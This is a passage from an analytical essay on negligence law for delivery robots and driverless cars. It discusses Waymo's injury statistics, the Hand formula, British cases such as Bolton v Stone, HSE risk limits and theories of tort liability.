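- **AIs drive 10% of the distance:** (0.9 × 1.0) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95
- **AIs drive 90% of the distance:** (0.1 × 1.0) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55

A small company whose system causes 0.8 injuries per million kilometres passes at first and later fails, although its cars drive as they did before. Diamantis considers it an advantage that the standard rises as AI improves and spreads. He also says that the rule encourages firms to release all the systems that make people safer overall, and no others.

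The second claim depends on which driver the system replaces. Even when AIs drive 90% of the distance, the system at 0.8 makes the roads safer if it replaces a human and more dangerous if it replaces a typical AI. The standard may also stop rising if one company dominates. If the system at 0.8 were the only AI on the road and drove 90% of the distance, the bar would be 0.82 and the system would pass. A lone system that beats the human average passes at any market share, because the bar is an average of its own figure and the human one.

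The larger problem for an injured bystander is that the rule judges the system by its overall record and gives little weight to what happened in her accident. A system with a good record is not negligent even if it runs a red light and hits her. If someone leaps in front of a system with a bad record and is hit, the system is still negligent, unless the court also requires that bad driving caused that injury.

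### Other machines as the measure

A court could instead compare the robot with similar robots, or with the best one available. This has some appeal after an accident, because if a rival's delivery robot has a rear sensor that would have detected Perez, it is hard to argue that nobody could have built such a sensor.

Requiring every maker to match the safest one would make all the others negligent at any given time, including those whose robots are much safer than people. The safest maker might also have achieved its record on easier streets or at a price few customers would pay. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not the best possible care. A rival's better design is good evidence that a precaution was feasible, but the Hand formula is the test for whether it was worth taking.

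Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, would introduce the comparison with machines gradually. He thinks suppliers are probably strictly liable when their machines injure someone, while a person who causes the same injury is liable only if negligent. This difference makes automation more expensive even where it would prevent accidents. So if a supplier can show that its autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would apply negligence instead, judging what the machine did rather than how it was designed. The supplier would still pay any damages.

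Once computers are safer than people and are practical substitutes for them, he would judge people against computers. People could still drive, but their best efforts might no longer be enough to avoid liability. Eventually the same standard would apply to computers too.

Abbott probably overstates how strict the present law is, since most of product liability already depends on reasonableness. Where liability is stricter than that, the first stage of the proposal would take a claim away from injured bystanders, who never chose to rely on the machine. Bystanders would benefit from the general fall in accidents, but that would not compensate those who are still injured.

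### What Waymo's injury figures measure

Comparing records requires reliable injury rates, and Waymo publishes the most detailed ones. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

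| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It takes the human figures from police records and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where it drives most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported to the police, but doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

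Better matching might shrink these large differences, but it probably would not remove them. The human group includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo says it cannot produce a rate for sober drivers alone because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It does cite an insurance study, which Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, that compared Waymo's cars with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than cars in general, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

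The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figures also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a bus driver braked hard for a Waymo and missed it, the figures would not include passengers who fell.

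Waymo's reported safety advantage depends heavily on which city's human drivers it is compared with. Its rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mainly because the human rates differ so much.

### How far a fleet must drive to count deaths

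Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference from human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet that has driven ten million miles without a death may simply have been lucky.

If a fleet's true death rate per mile is *r*, and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles is *e*^(−*rN*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the human one, that chance must fall to 5% when *r* is the human rate:

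*N* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. A safer human baseline also raises it. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a British figure of one death per 192 million miles, which would require about 575 million miles without a death.

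When Koopman and Widen made this objection, driverless taxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. Waymo has since driven almost the distance in the first calculation, so the objection is becoming weaker for Waymo, though not for a newcomer. The independence assumption is still a weakness because all the cars run much the same software, so a single faulty update could cause a cluster of deaths that nobody would have expected from the earlier miles.

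Waymo has a reasonable argument for using injuries in the meantime. They are much more common than deaths, so a large difference shows up after fewer miles. It is less certain that injuries predict deaths accurately.

### Whether a good average excuses a careless act

Positive risk balance means that a technology causes less total harm than what it replaces. A German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing automated vehicles in 2017. Koopman and Widen accept it as a minimum but don't think it is enough, partly because the average may not show where the improvement comes from. Early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment. Their cars still did better than the national fleet because they had better safety equipment overall.

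Their more basic objection is that a low total can include deaths caused by plainly negligent driving. They imagine automated vehicles that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. Few people would tell the victims' families that the driving was reasonable.

Waymo has a milder version of this problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The company's taxis had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and it had recalled the software in December 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the incidents don't appear in the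 injury figures, but a human driver who kept passing stopped school buses would not be excused because he had never hit a child.

A low total can also hide risk transfer, a shift of danger from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, also recommended avoiding risk transfer to vulnerable groups.

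Waymo's record does not show this happening to pedestrians and cyclists, whose injury crashes have fallen by more than the average. But the published figures don't separate out children, blind people or wheelchair users. The Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's report, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Two contacts are too few to establish a trend, especially when we don't know how many children human drivers would have hit over the same distance.

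One reply is that human drivers kill nearly 40,000 people a year in the United States, and any delay in replacing them with something safer will lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that releasing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. On this view, punishing a company for seven pedestrian crashes is perverse when human drivers would have had 93.

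That is a strong argument against banning the cars, and regulators should give it a lot of weight, but it is a much weaker defence to a negligence claim. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients still has to compensate the one in whom she carelessly left a sponge. Liability for careless acts also would not put Waymo at a disadvantage against human drivers. Waymo would have about 180 injury crashes where the drivers it replaced would have had about 1,020, and each would be liable only for the crashes caused by their carelessness. The argument works better against a rule that imposes liability for a machine's act when a person would not be liable for the same act, which is the case Abbott had in mind.

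Koopman would replace the single average with several limits that a vehicle must meet separately. It must do no more total harm than comparable human-driven vehicles, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, obey the traffic rules unless it has a good reason not to, and avoid behaviour that would be negligent in a human. These limits seem right for deciding whether to license a fleet, but only the last bears directly on one injured person's claim. The limit on group risk also needs a tolerance, because if the groups are small enough, one of them will do worse by chance.

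### Simulating an attentive driver

To judge a single collision, somebody has to work out what the imagined human would have done. Waymo has built computer models that do this. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested one called NIEON, which simulates how quickly a non-impaired driver with "eyes on the conflict" would react and how hard they would brake or steer. The researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's system and the simulated human into 16 dangerous situations that other road users had created. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the simulated human avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

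The simulated human is always attentive, which no real driver is, so the model sets a fairly demanding standard for reactions. But the simulation starts with the robot's own speed and position at the moment the danger appears. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to separate emergency reactions from earlier caution. If Waymo's claim about Santa Monica rests on NIEON or a similar model, the simulated driver also approached the girl at 17 mph, so the model cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

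A rough calculation suggests how much the starting speed matters. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every foot travelled. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so if the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had reacted and braked just as well, it would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's simulated human slowed only from 17 to 14 mph, a drop of 93, but that is still enough to stop a car travelling at 9 mph. A person with ordinary reactions who had passed the queue at 9 mph would therefore have done better than the robot did at 17. The main dispute is over whether reasonable care required anyone to go that slowly.

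Waymo (2026) describes its newer, more ambitious model, ReD (short for Reference Driver), as a careful and competent driver who can also anticipate a danger and avoid getting into it. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind ReD. Its simulated driver predicts what other vehicles may do and makes a new plan once events become surprising enough. The researchers used three situations, none of which involved a pedestrian. They adjusted the model to fit human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the lane, then tested it on a case where a car fails to yield at an intersection.

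That is very different from a child hidden behind a line of cars. The simulated driver also tries to maintain a desired speed, so somebody has to decide what speed a careful person would want beside a school at 8:30 in the morning. NHTSA's investigators face the same decision, and would still face it with a better model of drivers' reactions.

The comparators give different answers in Santa Monica:

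| Comparator | What a court would ask | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive human who arrives at the same speed | Would the human have hit her more slowly? | No, on Waymo's figures |
| A careful and competent human | Would such a driver have been going 17 mph there? | Disputed |
| People and machines combined (Diamantis) | Does the fleet injure people less often than average? | Almost certainly, so it was not negligent |
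| The best available machine | Would a rival system have slowed sooner? | Unknown without testing one |
| A computer, for human drivers (Abbott) | Would a person who hit her at 14 mph be liable? | Probably, if a safer machine was a practical substitute |

The second question suits a negligence claim best. The first leaves out most of what a careful driver does near a school, and the answer to the third would be the same if the car had been going 40 mph.

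### Robots with no human counterpart

Driverless cars are unusual because they can be compared with millions of human drivers and a century of crash records. No agency keeps a similar count of how often pedestrians knock each other over on sidewalks. Humanoid robots do many jobs that people do, but hardly anyone records injuries to bystanders per box carried.

A court can still compare a robot with a human when judging a single act. It could compare a reversing delivery robot with a person pulling a loaded cart of the same weight backward through pedestrians. That person would look behind him, go slowly and stop if he lost sight of the path. The comparison needs the cart because a pedestrian who steps back without looking does much less damage than a heavy machine.

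A fleet's safety record is usually best compared with that of whatever the robots replace, per job done. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delivery by car injures three bystanders per million orders, two of them cyclists in the road and one a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Sidewalk robots injure two per million, both pedestrians on the sidewalk. The robots have a positive risk balance, but they double the rate of sidewalk injuries, which a city council would want to know before approving them. The council should also ask how much evidence supports the robots' injury rate. By the same arithmetic as for deaths, an operator would need about 1.5 million deliveries without an injury to show a rate below two per million.

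Some dangers have no human equivalent. Cutting the power stops many machines safely, but it can make a standing humanoid collapse onto whoever is beside it. For these dangers, engineers test for the absence of unreasonable risk, which requires no comparison with a human. Koopman and Widen explain that a leading automotive safety standard defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. Engineers identify each hazard and reduce the risk until it is no longer unreasonable.

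How the definition applies depends mostly on what the person judging considers acceptable. It can also miss a robot that is mediocre at everything. Koopman imagines a city where every automated car drives like an average 18-year-old. There might be no particular defect to repair, but the roads could be more dangerous than before. An operator with no human baseline should therefore also compare its robots' injury rate with that of similar robots and with their own earlier record.

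## Deciding how much precaution is enough

A company can nearly always make a robot a little safer by adding a sensor, lowering its speed, hiring more people to watch the video, or keeping it indoors. Negligence law doesn't require every such precaution, since keeping the robots indoors would end sidewalk delivery. Courts therefore need a way to decide which precautions a company had to take. American lawyers usually begin with a formula that Judge Learned Hand wrote in a case about a sunken barge.

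### The barge in New York harbor

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the absence of a bargee, the man employed to look after a barge, counted against the barge's owner, who was claiming for its loss. On 4 January 1944 the barge, the *Anna C*, lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its lines badly in a strong wind. All six barges broke loose, and the *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon and had not come back.

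Hand went through more than a dozen earlier cases and found no general rule about absent bargees. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary with the place and time. They are the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for failing to take the precaution if

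*B* < *P* × *L*

A storm or a crowded harbour increases the expected harm. The burden of precaution includes lost freedom as well as money, since Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

He put no numbers into the formula. He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, it was fair to require a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. The owner recovered in full for the collision damage but bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

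That division shows a difficulty with the formula as Hand stated it. His P was the chance that the barge would break away. The court thought a bargee on board would not have changed that chance, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored him. But he would have found the leak and called the tugs, so the benefit of having him there was that he could have prevented the sinking, which was only part of the accident.

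### Comparing each precaution with the harm it prevents

The law review article *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* deals with this by treating P as the difference that a precaution makes to the probability of injury. A precaution can also make an injury less severe, as the bargee would have done. In its marginal form, the formula therefore compares the cost of one added precaution with the fall in expected harm, meaning probability times loss, that this precaution alone produces:

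*cost of the precaution* < *expected harm without it* − *expected harm with it*

The total cost of accidents includes both the harm and the money spent on preventing it, so a precaution lowers that total only if it prevents more harm than it costs. This is the economic reason for considering precautions one at a time. In the graph in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, the line for precautions slopes upward because each further step tends to cost more. A company may stop when the next step costs more than the harm it would prevent.

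Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's 1,000 delivery robots cause two serious injuries a year, each resulting in a loss of $1.5 million. The company could fit a better rear sensor and then add another measure, such as extra remote staff.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Injuries prevented per year | Harm prevented per year | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | $800,000 | 0.8 | $1.2 million | Yes |
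| Further measure | $500,000 | 0.2 | $300,000 | No |

A claimant's lawyer could make the further measure look cheap by comparing its cost with the $1.8 million of harm that remains after the company fits the sensor, even though the measure would not prevent most of that harm. The lawyer could also hide the measure's poor value by combining it with the sensor, since the two together cost $1.3 million and prevent $1.5 million of harm. A company could make the sensor look too expensive by pricing it only as part of a luxury package that fails the test.

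The answer also depends on the estimates. If the sensor makes robots stop so abruptly that people trip over them, causing 0.3 new injuries a year, it prevents a net 0.5 injuries a year. That is worth $750,000, and the formula no longer requires the sensor. The company usually has the best data for these estimates, while an injured pedestrian has almost none.

### Small risks in British law

British judges weigh similar factors without a formula, and have had particular trouble with risks that are real but tiny. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords heard the claim of Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house when a cricket ball hit her. The batsman had hit it almost 100 yards, over a fence that rose about 17 feet above the level of the pitch. Players had hit balls into the road only about six times in about 30 years.

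Anyone could foresee that it might happen again. The Lords still held that the club had not been negligent, because the chance of hitting a person was so small that a reasonable club could disregard it. Lord Reid thought the case was close to the borderline and would have decided it differently if the risk had been more than extremely small. According to Casebriefs' summary, he thought courts should not take into account how difficult the remedy would be. That is much stricter than Hand's formula, which never requires a precaution if it is expensive enough.

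Reid returned to the subject in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, reported in 1967, when he gave the Privy Council's judgment on the oil fire in Sydney Harbour. The trial judge had found that the ship's officers would have regarded a fire as possible only in very exceptional circumstances. Reid held that a reasonable person neglects even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineers had no such reason, because spilling the oil was an offence and wasted money, and they could have removed the risk simply by stopping the spill.

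So British law does accept cost as a reason to leave a risk alone, at least when the risk is small. Many robot precautions are more like stopping the oil than raising the cricket club's fence. If engineers can reduce the reversing speed by changing one setting, and this adds only a few seconds to each delivery, the company can't excuse itself by showing that reversing accidents are rare. Reid added that *Bolton* would almost certainly have been decided differently if the activity had been unlawful, so the case would be little help to the operator of a robot that crosses a road on red.

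Operators should also be careful about quoting the risk per trip, because they choose sensors for the whole fleet and should compare the cost with the fleet's yearly total of injuries. If the invented fleet makes three million deliveries a year, and the chance of a serious injury on any one delivery is one in 1.5 million, it seriously injures about two people every year. The per-delivery figure makes such an injury seem as unlikely as Miss Stone's, but Reid thought a mathematician would expect a ball to hit someone in that road only once in thousands of years. In a 1977 case about cricket balls that kept landing on neighbouring houses and gardens, an English appeal judge thought the club was negligent each time a ball did damage.

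A precaution that wouldn't make bystanders safer is not required, however cheap it is. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), a cricket ball had hit a woman in the eye as she walked through a London park. A lower court awarded her nearly £17,000 because the council had put up no warning. The High Court reversed the decision because any passer-by could see grown men playing cricket and should have assumed they were using a hard ball. A sign saying that robots operate in the area may be equally useless to someone who can already see a robot. A reversing alarm is more useful, because a pedestrian can't see in advance that a robot is about to back up.

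The council also relied on the Compensation Act 2006, which allows a court to consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent or limit a desirable activity. The High Court thought the provision irrelevant to a missing warning. A delivery company might use it to resist a precaution that would end its service in a district, but would have trouble using it to avoid fitting a rear sensor.

### When the cost is grossly disproportionate

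British workplace law favours safety in this comparison. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow sued over an unsafe road in a mine. A statute required the owner to keep the roof and sides secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal said the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could omit the precaution only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner also had to prove the disproportion, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains. In a negligence claim, the injured person bears that burden.

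*Edwards* interpreted a statutory duty, so a pedestrian suing in negligence can't automatically rely on its test. It matters to bystanders today mainly because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the test to risks that businesses create for the public as well as for their workers. HSE tells its inspectors to ignore whether a particular company can afford a precaution, so a struggling start-up must meet the same standard as a rich competitor.

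Neither the courts nor HSE has ever put a number on gross disproportion, but HSE's specialists have rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from the position HSE took at a 1987 public inquiry. For low risks to the public, the starting factor is two, which means a company must take a precaution costing up to twice the value of the harm it prevents. The factor is ten for high risks to the public and up to three for risks to workers.

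With a factor of two, the robot company would have to spend up to $600,000 to prevent $300,000 of harm. The further measure costs $500,000, so it is now required.

An economist would object that this wastes $200,000, which could prevent more injuries elsewhere. HSE answers partly that the estimates are unreliable and that it is better to err on the side of safety. Its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the further measure prevented 0.6 injuries a year instead of 0.2, it would be worth $900,000 and pass even the plain Hand formula. This argument justifies a safety margin when the evidence is poor. It is less convincing for a fleet with years of good injury data, and a company running one would need some other reason to spend more than the value of the harm it prevents.

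### Limits on the risk of death

A comparison of costs and benefits sets no ceiling on risk. If a precaution is expensive enough, the company may leave people in serious danger. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* therefore adds guidelines for the yearly risk of death to an individual:

- **Above 1 in 10,000:** normally unacceptable for members of the public, whatever the benefits. The corresponding figure for workers is 1 in 1,000.
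- **Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million:** tolerable if the company has reduced the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.
- **Below 1 in a million:** broadly acceptable, though the company must still take any reasonably practicable precautions.

HSE stresses that these limits are not rigid and says the upper ones rarely make a difference, because most British industries keep risks well below them. In the late 1990s, the risk of death from gas in the home and elsewhere, averaged over the whole population, was about 1 in 1.5 million a year.

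An average can hide much higher risks to some people. Suppose that robots kill one person every five years in a city of a million people. The average risk is 1 in 5 million a year. But if half of the deaths are among 500 garage attendants, street vendors and others who work beside the robots' routes, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the upper limit for the public. HSE asks companies to assess the risk to a hypothetical person who is heavily exposed, which would reveal this higher risk.

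These limits apply only to deaths. A company can't use 1 in a million as a general standard of safety, because a death is much worse than a bruise. HSE's published money values from 2003 give an idea of the difference. The last column below, calculated from those values, gives the yearly probability at which each injury has the same expected cost as a 1 in a million chance of death.

| Outcome | HSE's value | Probability with the same expected cost |
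|---|---|---|
| Death | £1,336,800 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Permanently incapacitating injury | £207,200 | about 1 in 155,000 |
| Serious injury, full recovery within months | £20,500 | about 1 in 15,300 |
| Minor cuts and bruises | £300 | about 1 in 224 |

Engineers need separate limits for injuries of different severity, including limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person. A limit of 1 in a million for bruises would rule out almost every machine that moves among people, and a limit of 1 in 224 for deaths would permit far too many.

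The result of the sensor example also depends on the money value assigned to an injury. HSE's figure for a permanently incapacitating injury is far below $1.5 million, even after two decades of inflation. With a value like that, the sensor would probably fail the plain Hand formula and pass only with a disproportion factor. Even someone who knows what a precaution costs and how many injuries it prevents must decide how much an injury matters before applying the formula.

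### The injuries that remain

If the robot company fits the sensor and stops there, its fleet will still seriously injure about 1.2 people a year, at a cost of $1.8 million. Assuming it was careful in every other way, those people will lose their negligence claims and bear the cost themselves. Miss Stone also lost her claim. Lord Radcliffe saw nothing unfair in making the cricket club compensate her, but thought negligence depended on culpability. The club apparently let her keep the damages a lower court had awarded, according to *Bolton v Stone (1951)* in The New Oxford Companion to Law.

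Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, thought this outcome was mostly sensible. He argued that the Hand formula leads companies to spend the right amount on safety, and that courts had been following its logic long before Hand wrote it down. On this view, a bystander's injury counts as much as an equal loss to a customer or the company, and gets no extra weight even though she gains nothing from the robot. The test is whether total gains exceed total losses, even if the people who gain never compensate the people who lose.

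Scholars still disagree about whether Posner described the law correctly. Levmore (2019), in *Richard Posner and the Negligence Principle*, agreed that the formula comes close to the principle that dominates tort law. Hylton (2024) also thinks the economic theory successfully explains the common law of torts. Richard Wright is much more sceptical. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, he found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions during five decades as a federal judge and never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. The barge case gives Wright some support, since Hand assigned no values to the three variables and ended by asking what was fair to require. But Hand explained that requirement by pointing to the crowded harbour and the risk of careless work, so the variables played some part in his reasoning.

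Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that a victim's rights should depend on whether the victim and the injurer imposed similar risks on each other, not on a calculation of everyone's interests. Two drivers on the same road impose roughly equal risks, so neither can complain merely because the other was driving. A pedestrian imposes almost no risk on a heavy delivery robot, and still less on the company that owns it. Under Fletcher's principle, the company would have to pay if the robot injured her, unless the company had an excuse, even if no further precaution had been worth its cost.

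This is attractive for bystanders but doesn't fit much of existing law, since pedestrians generally have to prove that a human driver was careless. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, also finds no convincing moral reason to care about reciprocity for its own sake. He argues that it matters less than how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. Slavny's considerations still lead to the same result as Fletcher's for someone like Perez, who could do very little to avoid the robot and gained nothing from its trip. The results would differ for a customer who steps in front of a robot to photograph it while it is bringing her dinner.

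Keating starts from fair terms of cooperation between strangers, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. People may expose each other to some risk, because nobody could do much otherwise, but the terms have to be acceptable to the person who gets hurt as well as to those who benefit. Cheap meals for many people don't cancel out one person's fractured spine, because the person who is hurt isn't the one who gets the benefit. Keating would spread the cost of accidents among those who benefit from the activity, even at some loss of efficiency. In the invented fleet, $1.8 million spread over three million deliveries comes to 60 cents each. A customer seems to have little reason to refuse to pay that and leave a stranger with the whole loss.

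Contractualism is a related family of theories, best known from the work of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it, and they compare individual complaints without adding them together. They disagree about how to describe the complaint of someone who faces a small risk.

Some compare what each person stands to gain or lose before anyone knows who will be hurt. If the fleet operates among 500,000 people, the further measure would lower each person's yearly risk of serious injury by 1 in 2.5 million, which is worth about 60 cents a year at the value used above. If the company passed on the cost, a customer who orders 50 times a year would pay about $8 a year for the measure. On this view, the company may leave it out because the customer's complaint about paying would be stronger than a bystander's complaint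 about the added risk. The bystander could reply that she shouldn't have to accept even a tiny risk for somebody else's convenience.

Others look at what will actually happen. Without the measure, one more person will probably be seriously injured every five years, which is far worse than anyone having to pay an extra $8 a year. Since contractualists don't add up the customers' payments, the measure seems to be required. But this reasoning makes it hard to say when enough precautions have been taken, because almost every delivery van, bicycle and bus service will eventually injure someone whom one more precaution would have protected, and no single passenger or customer would lose much by paying for it.

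Defenders of cost-benefit reasoning emphasize this point. Lord Porter observed in *Bolton* that nobody could safely drive a car if the mere possibility of an accident were enough to establish negligence. Money is also limited. The sensor costs $1 million per injury prevented and the further measure costs $2.5 million, so a company or city that insists on the further measure may have less to spend on something that would protect more people. People who are bystanders to one activity are also customers of another, so over a lifetime most of them may do better under a rule that permits worthwhile risks than under one that lets every exposed person object.

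This last reply works less well for people who repeatedly lose out. A blind pedestrian who never orders from the robots may face more danger from them than anyone else and get nothing back. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, emphasised that testing endangers road users who did not agree to it. According to notes on his talk, he wanted automated vehicles to be 100 times safer than human drivers, with one factor of ten for uncertainty and another for the redistribution of risk. That seems excessive, given how many people human drivers would injure before cars like Waymo's met that standard.

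The defenders have a stronger case on precautions than on compensation. If the company had to pay for every injury its robots caused, it would still save money by fitting the sensor and lose money by adding the further measure, so its spending on safety would be the same. But the company and its customers, instead of the people on the sidewalk, would pay for the remaining $1.8 million of harm. Economists still have reasons to prefer negligence, which encourages pedestrians to be careful and doesn't discourage companies from replacing more dangerous vehicles with robots. Neither reason is very strong when the injured person had already waited for the robot to go by.

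## What technical standards, statutes and common practice prove

A company accused of leaving out a precaution can answer that its competitors leave it out too, and that its robot broke no law and meets an international safety standard. The injured person may have evidence against the company, such as a broken traffic rule or a rival's better sensor. With evidence of either kind, a court may not have to work out the costs and benefits of a precaution from scratch, but little of it is decisive in a negligence claim.

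*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported American decisions in which someone relied on a standard. It finds that compliance is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself. The sample is fairly small. Hurwitz and Lu drafted the article with ChatGPT's help, and one database number appears under two case names, so anyone relying on a particular citation should check it. The general finding is more reliable because it fits a rule that American courts have followed since a 1932 shipping case.

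### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the coast from Virginia. They passed a sheltered anchorage, the Delaware Breakwater, around midnight in fair weather. A government weather station had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds that evening, but the tugs' masters missed it because their radios, which they had bought themselves, were not working. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of a milder forecast that morning. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each line sank off New Jersey.

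In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held tugs liable because their owner had not supplied radios, even though only one shipping line did. He considered much the same factors that he included in his formula for the sunken barge fifteen years later. A good receiver cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and warned crews of dangers they could not learn about otherwise. He thought common practice usually matches reasonable care but cannot define it, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

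Lawyers cite *The T.J. Hooper* for the rule that an entire industry can be negligent. Hand didn't need that rule to decide the case. Hurwitz and Lu describe the custom as sailing without radios, but Hand found no custom at all, because some tugs had radios and some did not. That narrower ground is probably more useful against robot companies. If a few of them fit a cheap rear sensor that works, the rest can't excuse leaving it out on the ground that others do the same.

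Custom deserves respect mainly because it reflects experience, and Hurwitz and Lu point out that there is little experience with a new technology. Coco's robots reached Chicago only in late 2024, so the usual practice on the city's sidewalks may be whatever two companies happened to try first. Courts do defer heavily to the customs of doctors, but doctors, unlike AI engineers, belong to a licensed profession that can discipline its members.

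A company's own safety policy can be stronger evidence than its industry's habits. If the company tells staff to watch every reversing manoeuvre and they stop doing so, a claimant can use the lapse to show carelessness. A public promise to follow best practice helps the claimant less, because courts usually want proof that somebody relied on the promise or that it increased the risk. Pedestrians hit by a robot have rarely read the company's website beforehand.

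### Breaking a safety statute

Many American states apply a doctrine called negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish breach. The claimant still has to show that the statute was meant to protect people like her from the kind of harm she suffered, and that the violation caused that harm. English judges instead treat the violation as evidence of carelessness and ask separately whether Parliament meant to let injured people sue under the statute.

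Courts readily adopt a specific instruction, such as New York's old rule requiring lights on vehicles at night, as the standard of care, but they treat a general instruction to be safe as one factor to consider. Arizona's statute on delivery devices has both kinds. Its duty to yield to pedestrians is specific and protects people like Perez from injuries like hers, but a court applying its rule against unreasonable interference with pedestrians still has to decide what is unreasonable.

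Legal limits on speed and weight help a claimant only if the excess contributed to her injury. Suppose a robot carrying a large order exceeds a city's weight limit by ten kilograms. If it stops on a kerb ramp and traps a wheelchair user in the road, the extra weight did not contribute to the harm. If it rolls over her foot, the extra weight may have contributed.

A missing permit is usually weak evidence of negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne*, a New York case of 1926, an unlicensed practitioner had injured a patient, and the trial judge let the jury infer negligence from the lack of a licence. The appeal court disagreed, because practising without a licence does not show that the treatment was careless. An operator that never obtained a city permit could likewise argue that the missing permit does not show that its robot reversed carelessly.

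Courts also excuse some violations, especially when obeying the statute would have created more danger. A robot that leaves the sidewalk without permission to get around a person who has collapsed has a reasonable excuse, provided the road is clear.

### Obeying the rules

Arizona requires an agent capable of monitoring or controlling the device, and a remote operator who could have taken over but was looking at another screen might satisfy that requirement. A jury could still find that reasonable care required someone to watch the robot as it backed up among pedestrians, because a statute normally sets only a minimum. Hurwitz and Lu think companies often wrongly assume that regulatory compliance will protect them from injury claims.

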